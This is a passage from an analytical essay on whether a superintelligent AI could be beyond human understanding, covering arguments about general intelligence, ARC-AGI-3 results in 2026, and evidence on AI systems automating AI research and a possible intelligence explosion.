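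In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that human minds are not general, by which he means able to learn anything that another agent can learn. He takes one example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and a device reconnected them in a random order, even in infancy, the brain would still receive the same information. But LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well as before, because it relies on signals from neighbouring points arriving close together.

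This is an example of a limit that comes from how the brain is wired rather than how much it can hold. People could probably get around it with instruments. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so engineers could record which fibres tend to fire together, work out the original order, and build a second device to restore it. The engineers would understand the problem even though the patient's brain couldn't solve it.

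Another of Yampolskiy's examples is harder to answer. Computer programs can predict a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye. A doctor can use such a program as she would use a thermometer, but she can't tell from a correct answer which features of the photograph it depends on. The program lets her find out more without necessarily understanding more. Yampolskiy also proposes a way to identify tasks that are beyond people. We could estimate how fast a person learns and show that a particular task would take more than 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan, though a fast computer could learn it in seconds. That would show that no individual could learn the task alone, but not that it was beyond a community whose members leave notes for their successors.

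Levy gives evidence of how little even clever people can work out alone. In 1846, two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island. The crews were well equipped, and their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but all of them died. A little over fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the local Netsilik Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed. In 1861, members of an expedition across Australia ground the seeds of the nardoo plant into flour, as they had seen Aboriginal people do. They didn't know to roast the seeds first, so the flour filled their stomachs while depriving them of vitamin B.

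Levy thinks people seem to have evolved to copy one another rather than work things out. In one experiment, researchers pulled sweets toward themselves using a rake with its tines down, and many of the sweets slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, but children copied the inefficient method. Copying is useful in the long run because it lets each generation inherit techniques that no individual could have invented.

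If culture lets people do this much more than their own ingenuity would allow, it might also help them understand some of a superintelligence's discoveries. Levy expects the machines' innovations to spread to us, as innovations have often spread even between hostile groups, so that our abilities rise along with theirs. But he accepts that machines might build a better culture than ours and leave us behind.

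However, Levy's evidence is mainly about what people can do rather than what they understand. He says that experts often don't understand their own tools in detail, and that a group can benefit from a food taboo without knowing why it works. Amundsen needed to know how to dress for the cold, but he didn't need to know the physics of why furs keep a person warm. Culture could let people use a superintelligence's inventions for centuries without anyone understanding them. Science does better because it passes on explanations as well as techniques, but those explanations came from people with minds like ours, and we can't assume that a superintelligence's explanations would be as easy to pass on.

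### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes between what a mind can achieve directly and what it can achieve indirectly, by building something better. A person can't lift a car but can build a crane that does. People who built a superintelligence would match it only indirectly, and they may be able to achieve far less directly. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could grasp problems that are effectively beyond the direct reach of minds that are only faster or more numerous.

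This is a serious problem for the arguments from universality and from tools, because both let people count outside help. If any help is allowed, the conclusion is almost trivial. As another of Aaronson's commenters put it, an AI's programmers would then count as its intellectual equals, because they could run it.

Help increases a person's understanding only if it leaves her with an explanation. Algebra does, because she still does the reasoning. A computer that prints "true" after a week's calculation gives her a fact but not the reason it is true. A participant in the DragonGod thread hopes that connecting brains to computers will enlarge our working memory. That might give people new explanations, but if it changed them enough, the people who understood those explanations would no longer have minds like ours. Yampolskiy is less hopeful, and thinks that a person merged with a superior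 machine would add nothing and eventually become a bottleneck.

Defenders of universality can fairly say that there is no sharp line here, since writing also changed how people think, and nobody says that a literate person has only indirect access to a long argument. Scheffer's test still helps. She understands the argument if she can say, without asking the machine, what would follow from a change in it, however much help she had getting there. The theory of computation doesn't guarantee that she will ever reach that point.

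### Ten million lines

Suppose a machine proves a theorem in ten million lines, each of them easy to follow. A mathematician who reads a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, will finish in about nine and a half years. Some mathematicians have spent about that long on a single problem. If the proof has a billion lines, she will need about 950 years.

A hundred mathematicians could divide up the billion lines and finish in nine and a half years. Each would then know that her own ten million lines were correct, but none would know why the theorem was true. To understand why, they would need summaries. If they can summarize every hundred lines in one, they can reduce the billion lines to ten million, and those to 100,000, which one person can read in about five weeks.

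The universality thesis is most attractive here, because people are good at finding summaries and get better at it as they invent new concepts. But a summary may not always exist. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that, within a given set of axioms, some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Stronger axioms can make some of those proofs much shorter, but people would have to think of the axioms and have a reason to believe them.

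Some participants in the DragonGod thread doubt that the question matters. One says it isn't important for the risks of AI, or for any other practical purpose he can think of, whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand in a billion years. Another gives the example of a medieval lord facing an opponent who makes gunpowder. The lord has the same kind of brain and could eventually learn the chemistry, but on the day of the battle he has no idea what is going on. Similarly, a government that has to decide by Friday whether to rely on the billion-line proof can't wait 950 years.

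With more time, the difference between a gap of degree and a gap of kind can matter a great deal. If the gap is one of degree, every improvement helps. A summary half as long takes half as long to read, and readers can start with the most important parts. They can also check lines at random. If one line in every 10,000 is wrong, a mathematician who checks 100,000 of them will almost certainly find a mistake within five weeks. But a single wrong line can ruin a proof, and if only one in the whole billion is wrong, her chance of finding it is one in 10,000. If the gap is one of kind, and the proof relies on concepts she can't form, reading more of it won't bring her any closer to seeing why the theorem is true.

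Each kind of gap may be more common in some subjects than in others. Davidmanheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, points out that people can watch games by AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, and follow most of what it does, because the rules of chess limit how strange its play can be. He is less sure about the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished experts with a move now known as move 37. The move might be impossible to understand in the terms experts used then, or it might belong to a new style that people can learn by changing how they think about the game.

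## The case that intelligence is not a single scale

The spider comparison places the spider, the person and the machine on a single scale of intelligence, as Urban's staircase drawing does. Some critics say no such scale exists. If they are right, the phrase "as far above us as we are above spiders" has no definite meaning.

### Squirrels and acorns

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks people picture intelligence as being like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius near the loud end. But nobody has a measurement that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. No person could do that, though squirrels are much worse than us at most other things.

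Kelly compares the idea of a single scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which rises from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. Every living species has been evolving for the same length of time, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

He accepts that machines will surpass us in many dimensions, and that some will think in ways no animal does, as an aeroplane flies in a way no bird does. But he expects a growing variety of "artificial aliens", and predicts that no single machine will outperform us at everything we do. Engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, he says, so a generalist will always lose to specialists. He also points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

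The trade-off is real, but it doesn't support the prediction. A machine that can't be the best possible at everything could still be better than us at everything, because our brains face trade-offs too and run on only about 20 watts. A modern phone takes better pictures than a cheap camera from 1990 and does sums faster than a calculator from that year, even though a specialised device could beat the phone at either. The comparison with industrial machines is also less reassuring for software. Specialised programs can pass tasks to one another in a fraction of a second, which cranes and lathes can't do, so it would hardly matter to anyone competing with the programs whether they counted as one entity or fifty.

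Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. This fits badly with the rest of his argument. If intelligence has many dimensions, we could be at the maximum only if we led on every one, and his example of the squirrel shows that we don't.

### When "far more intelligent" has a meaning

The table gives invented scores for a person and two machines on tests with no upper limit.

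| Ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 20 | 90 | 200 |
| Writing programs | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Persuading people | 70 | 40 | 700 |
| Handling everyday objects | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Machine A's average is 55 and the person's is 50, so the machine seems slightly more intelligent. If the last two abilities count double, the person scores higher, 60 to 45. We can't determine from the scores which weighting is right, and adding more abilities to the table would only create more possible weightings.

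Machine B is ahead in every row, so it has the higher average under any weighting. It scores at least ten times as high as the person in each row, so any weighted average will also be at least ten times as high. "Far more intelligent" then has a clear meaning without a single scale, although "ten times" still depends on the units of each test.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a great lead in virtually all domains of interest, so it describes something very like Machine B. Kelly's point about dimensions therefore doesn't make the definition meaningless, but it leaves the factual question of whether anyone will ever build Machine B or only more versions of Machine A.

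The spider comparison may not depend on Machine B. No person can tell a trapped moth from a raindrop by feeling a thread, as a spider can, but the spider still doesn't understand the library. An animal can be better than us at some things and lack the abilities it would need to understand us. We could be in the same position with a machine that was worse than us at many things.

### Strange intelligence

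The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop the case against a single scale in more detail. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another that is about as plausible would give a very different number.

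They also note that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs a scale of intelligence on its vertical axis. Eth and Davidson's model doesn't need such a scale because it measures research output instead, but for the same reason it can't show that the minds doing the research get any deeper.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind familiar to the extent that it thinks as we do, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. In one of their examples, researchers alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program that normally labels pictures well gets it badly wrong. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts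 against critics who take such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Humans also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from them that we lack general intelligence.

So neither one absurd error nor one brilliant result, such as a high IQ score, shows how much ability a system has overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far above us in some ways and far below us in others. She warns that superintelligence might catch people off guard if they expect a humanlike machine to come first.

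Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. This is harder to accept, because a different architecture explains why a machine's strengths and weaknesses don't match ours, but not why its weaknesses must stay below our level. A machine could be much better at some tasks than at others and still be better than people at all of them.

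### Learning instead of knowing

The AI researcher François Chollet, who has also argued against an intelligence explosion, thinks a list of skills is the wrong way to measure intelligence. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well a system turns limited experience into new skills. Notes from the Circus explains that he rejects skill lists because training and prior knowledge can hide an inability to cope with anything new.

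Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played for twenty years and the other for a month. A table of skills gives them the same score. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet's definition makes the second player more intelligent, at least at learning chess. By the same reasoning, a program that passes a law exam after training on millions of documents might be less intelligent than a student who has read fifty books. The jumping spiders that tended to change how they crossed the water after one failure also do better on this measure than we might expect.

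The definition changes what would have to be true for the spider comparison to hold. If a machine surpasses us only by needing fewer examples, the difference is one of degree, and we could learn the same things from more examples, provided that they fit into a lifetime. We would be in the spider's position only if some things were impossible for us to learn from any number of examples, and a machine could learn a thousand times as efficiently as we do without that being true.

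Learning efficiency isn't a single quantity either, because a mind can learn music quickly and chemistry slowly. Efficiency also depends on which resource we count.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

Chollet's definition is the basis of ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

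The scoring heavily penalizes trial and error. It divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the machine needed and squares the result, so a machine that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1% for that level. A machine that needs fewer actions than the person gets no bonus, and time spent thinking doesn't count.

These were some of the main results in 2026. The last column shows results when a model can use its maker's own features for keeping track of earlier reasoning.

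| Month | Model | Standard setup | With the maker's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the November scores in the last column come from *Results*, both by ARC Prize. The November scores for the standard setup are less certain because they come from a short news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

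The early failures fit the idea of strange intelligence well. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 attempts by two models. GPT-5.5 treated one unfamiliar game as the arcade classic Breakout because the two looked vaguely alike. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined the two facts to copy the target picture.

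In July the contrast was even greater. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it credits with solving a longstanding problem in mathematics. The scores were low partly because the test setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own test when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. That score is still well below what people can do.

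When GPT-5.6 came out, a blogger writing as Alberto predicted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, based on the trend, that models would master the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so in September, using its maker's features. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficient use of actions to remain a difference between people and AI.

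There are reasons to discount some of this progress. At launch, the foundation compared machines with the second-best of ten players, but its September report uses the median player, an easier standard. That change couldn't plausibly account for a rise from under 1% to over 60%. A more serious concern is that Opus 5 may have had practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, and Chollet's definition is supposed to discount that kind of training. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

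A system can also be efficient in actions but expensive to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the foundation paid human players roughly $13 per game, plus a bonus for each game they completed. The foundation estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

AI models' abilities are still uneven. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November, scores 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. The strongest models also lead on different tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra 65 to 62 on a general index of ability, but that Astra was 5.5 points ahead on a test of professional work, according to OpenAI. Kelly could fairly say that "the most intelligent AI" has no clear meaning here.

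Results from 2026 support Chilson and Schwitzgebel on how uneven AI is, but they also give reason to doubt that any particular weakness will last. The games cover only a small part of what people can do, since each has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and Faisal reports that its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. Because people can solve every game, we also can't tell from a perfect score whether a machine is slightly or unimaginably better than us.

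### Which abilities matter

Defenders of the argument can concede that intelligence isn't a single scale and reply that they don't need one. Good's and Bostrom's definitions cover more abilities than the argument uses. To improve itself, a machine has to be good at AI research. To get its way against human opposition, it would need to be good at strategy and persuasion. It could do all this without being able to fold a towel, just as people decide what happens to gorillas even though gorillas are better climbers.

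This reply is largely right, and there is some evidence for the part about research. HK01's *OpenAI推GPT-6.2 Astra及Sol 效能升成本降 更首達自我改進門檻* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, its first public model at that level. OpenAI says that, compared with 2024, this is like giving each of its researchers a capable extra engineer. But OpenAI was rating its own product, and the rating describes a very good assistant in one field.

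The reply also depends on research being one ability, when it is several. A researcher has to choose a question, design an experiment, notice when the equipment is faulty and decide when to give up. A machine that was superhuman at three of these and hopeless at the fourth would still have to wait for people to do that one. So the machine has to be at least adequate at everything the research requires. This is Machine B with a shorter list of abilities, which is much easier to achieve than the full list. Kelly adds that some of the work isn't thinking at all, and faster thinking doesn't make living cells respond to a drug any sooner.

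### Hard to understand without being higher

If intelligence is not a single scale, we can't estimate how far a future machine would be from us by extending a line from spiders through humans. That removes one reason to believe the spider comparison, but it doesn't make the machine easier to understand, and may make it harder.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that the stranger an intelligence is to us, the more easily we may fail to see what it is doing. They note that we find it hard even to understand an octopus's goals. This is because octopuses evolved in a very different environment and have very different brains, not because they are far more intelligent than us. A machine could likewise be hard to understand without being more intelligent than us on any scale.

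Strangeness makes a machine's abilities especially hard to predict. We can usually guess what else people can do from what they do well. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can also count the chairs in a room, so we don't check. But GPT-5.6 Sol's success in mathematics did not predict how well it would do at a simple game. Strangeness also makes a machine's work harder to check. An experienced accountant first looks where trainees usually make mistakes, but she wouldn't know where to look if a machine made errors no trainee would.

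GPT-6 Astra's games show how strangeness can affect explanations. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, such as "hub q2 (8↓)" for part of the state of a puzzle. The foundation's staff could work out what the notes meant with some effort. In the setup that produced the 99.9% score, Astra also carried its reasoning from move to move, but OpenAI's system hid that reasoning from the staff, so we can't tell from these games whether a person could have followed it.

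## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

The best-known objections to an intelligence explosion date from 2016 to 2022, before AI systems did much of the work at the companies that build them, so critics had to argue from people, tools and the history of science. We now also have measurements of AI systems doing AI research, though most come from the AI companies themselves.

### Making a cleverer mind

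In his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", Ted Chiang, who wrote the story about the metahumans, questions the assumption that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350. Many very clever people have lived, and none of them discovered how to make other people much cleverer.

A blogger's reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, says that fifty points is an unfairly large step, since fifty rounds would be enough if each mind could make another that was one point cleverer. But nobody knows how to add even one point. The blogger's better argument is that computing power is an "intelligence knob" that engineers can turn without understanding the networks they get. That is true, but the machine's own intelligence plays no part in turning this knob, because people still have to build the data centres.

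AI software is a better counterexample. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. The engineers who found those methods had no theory of how to make a mind smarter.

Chiang also discusses compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer designs a compiler that produces very fast programs, but has to translate it with an old compiler that produces slow ones. Her new compiler will run slowly at first, but she can use it to translate itself, which gives her a version that runs fast. If she does this again, she gets the same compiler, because the method of translation hasn't changed. To improve it further, someone would have to think of a better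 method, so AI's ability to keep improving itself depends on whether it can find new ideas as well as apply old ones.

Another of Chiang's examples is a program as capable as an average programmer that runs for a year at a hundred times human speed. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task. He thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole", as quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*.

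The usual reply is that developers would run many copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

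A million researchers can't finish a million days of one researcher's work in a single day, because nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an article by the economist Phil Trammell arguing that limits on working in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after machines take over research.

### Surgery, childhood and science

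In his talk on superintelligence, Maciej Cegłowski uses brain surgery as an example to make Chiang's point. He says he can't find the part of his brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the best surgeon in the world.

An AI company can experiment on copies of a model, so it doesn't need to know in advance what each part does. A surgeon has only one brain to work on, and one bad cut would end the experiment.

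Cegłowski also says that a mind needs a childhood, because people become intelligent by spending years in the world with others. This is only partly a problem for AI, because one model can do the learning and then be copied. But each new generation may need its own training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Companies can avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

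François Chollet raises a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation's tools and knowledge, not their brains. He adds that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and software, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thinks scientific progress has stayed roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

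Unlike the rest of science, AI research gains researchers as soon as a company installs better AI software. A better telescope helps astronomers, but their number grows only when universities train more. Chan and colleagues think this difference may also set AI apart from computer chips, which have long helped engineers design better chips. Chollet's example still shows that a field can need much more effort just to keep up the same pace.

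### Harder ideas and scarce chips

In the early 1970s, engineers were already doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that David Thorstad cites. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find in most fields. He also argues that growth meets bottlenecks, because the part of a process that can't speed up eventually limits how fast the whole process can go.

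Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of inventions that let more people build on shared results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* uses an economic model to identify two ways automated research could offset diminishing returns. Advances in one field can make research in other fields more productive, and the extra economic output can pay for more research.

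Chan and colleagues report estimates of r, the return on research, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range after machines took over all the research, and nothing else slowed them down, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This projection answers Thorstad's point about ideas but not his point about bottlenecks, because it assumes there are none.

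Computing power for experiments may be the most serious bottleneck. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments need little computing power, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments.

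A security scare in August 2026 showed how valuable chips are to researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company restricted work on its Astra model because it thought the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, Astra-class models' share of the chips for one kind of training fell by 59%, but researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. A million machine researchers would presumably have even more experiments to run on the same number of chips.

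Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own data by attempting problems and learning from which attempts succeed. But testing an idea in biology can take weeks, because the cells need time to grow. If this difference persists, AI could improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at biology.

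### What Anthropic measured

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described in detail how much the company's Claude models contribute to its work. The table shows the paper's main results and one later figure that Chan and colleagues report.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code written by Claude | a few percent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
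| Speed-up of a small training program | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| Claude's next step judged better than a researcher's, at points where the researcher went off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research work Claude completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The change in who writes the code is very large, but it doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic makes progress. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A longer program may not do more than a shorter one. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat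 lower, partly because other research has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

In the training-program test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Because the task has stayed the same, the rise in Claude's speedup from 3 times to 52 times is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work. It isn't evidence that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, since the result depends on how much waste the original code contained.

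The next-step test comes closer to measuring judgement, which critics say machines lack. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better choice. The 64% therefore comes only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. To work out who has the better judgement overall, we would need to know how often researchers go wrong, which Anthropic doesn't report.

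Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The experiment shows that AI can do some research very well once people have defined the problem and how to score the results.

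The share of research work that Claude completed with little supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. This may be the most striking result in the table, because it covers real work rather than a test. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, according to the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

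### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The company had set this goal a year earlier and made the measurements that showed it had succeeded. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of AI a day at public prices. In total, agents worked 3.1 standard eight-hour days for every day that people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person could do in one would still count as a full day.

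Other results suggest the agents are useful. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions. But humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

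OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that overall progress will probably not speed up as much as these figures do.

### Tests outside the companies

The Decoder describes a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, based on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made 82 improvements that together cut the training time by a factor of 33. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions to the competition so far.

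This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, but Anthropic's program started with plenty of waste in it, while the competitors had already removed most of the obvious waste from theirs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises a program to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that many observers think agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot can't reach the higher branches, it will speed up the harvest for a while and then stop helping.

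In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published an independent test of more open-ended work. AI agents wrote two papers on questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers rejected both. Two papers are too few to generalize from. Chan and colleagues mention another automated system that came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops generally accept more preliminary work than conferences do, so these results are compatible. They suggest that AI can produce passable research but may not yet satisfy the people who know the question best.

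### Why automation is not yet acceleration

People still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (METR, 2026). The loosest definition includes any feedback from AI to AI research, and by that definition it is clearly already happening. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote the METR note, prefer to ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if nobody added researchers or computing power.

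A company can automate a great deal without getting close to this. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, and agents start doing all of it instantly. She finishes a project in 60% of the time, so she works about 1.7 times as fast. To go faster, she needs help with the rest of her work. Anthropic has already found that its agents write code faster than people can review it.

Faster progress wouldn't prove that AI was the cause either, because companies keep adding staff and chips, which might explain the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could also be helping a lot while the pace stays the same, because progress would have slowed without it.

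Some accelerations would also be temporary. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each costing $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Making that step even cheaper can save at most another $500,000, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, especially parts where a computer can check the result quickly.

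*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that improving one component doesn't necessarily make a system better at research in general. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from many small improvements rather than rare insights. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, it argues, people could concentrate on choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. Each researcher would then be much more productive, but the pace of progress would still depend on how fast people could choose problems.

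### 9% against 15%

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the feedback loop. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.

By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the best models' score by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort by making the AI researchers more productive, which requires a gain of about 15% in research productivity per point. They estimate that the actual gain since companies introduced coding agents is about 9% per point, so 4.5 points would multiply the effort by only about 1.5. Each round of improvement would then bring the next one more slowly,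 unless the company added people or chips.

The estimate of 9% relies on people's reports of how much AI helps them, which vary widely. In a METR survey, technical workers put the benefit at between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's staff said about four times. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that r is 1. Using the range from Chan and colleagues, the same formula gives a threshold of about 13% when r is 1.2 and about 8% when r is 1.9. A gain of 9% would already exceed the lower threshold.

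I don't think this shows that an explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. It does show that the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured well, and those numbers may be changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR's two authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the reasons to expect it to fizzle out.

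### Forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues say that, on some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take months. In *Automating AI Research*, published in Import AI in May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that he had reluctantly come to believe machines would soon do AI research from end to end. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a 10% chance of full automation by the end of the year, apparently 2026.

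Someone could accept all of these forecasts about automation and still expect chip supply or slow experiments to hold back progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further. According to the title of its November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, the intelligence explosion now looks likely to happen in 2027.

People may also decide to slow AI development. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. In Chalmers' terms, such a slowdown would be a defeater, not evidence that AI systems can't improve themselves.

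### How to test the loop

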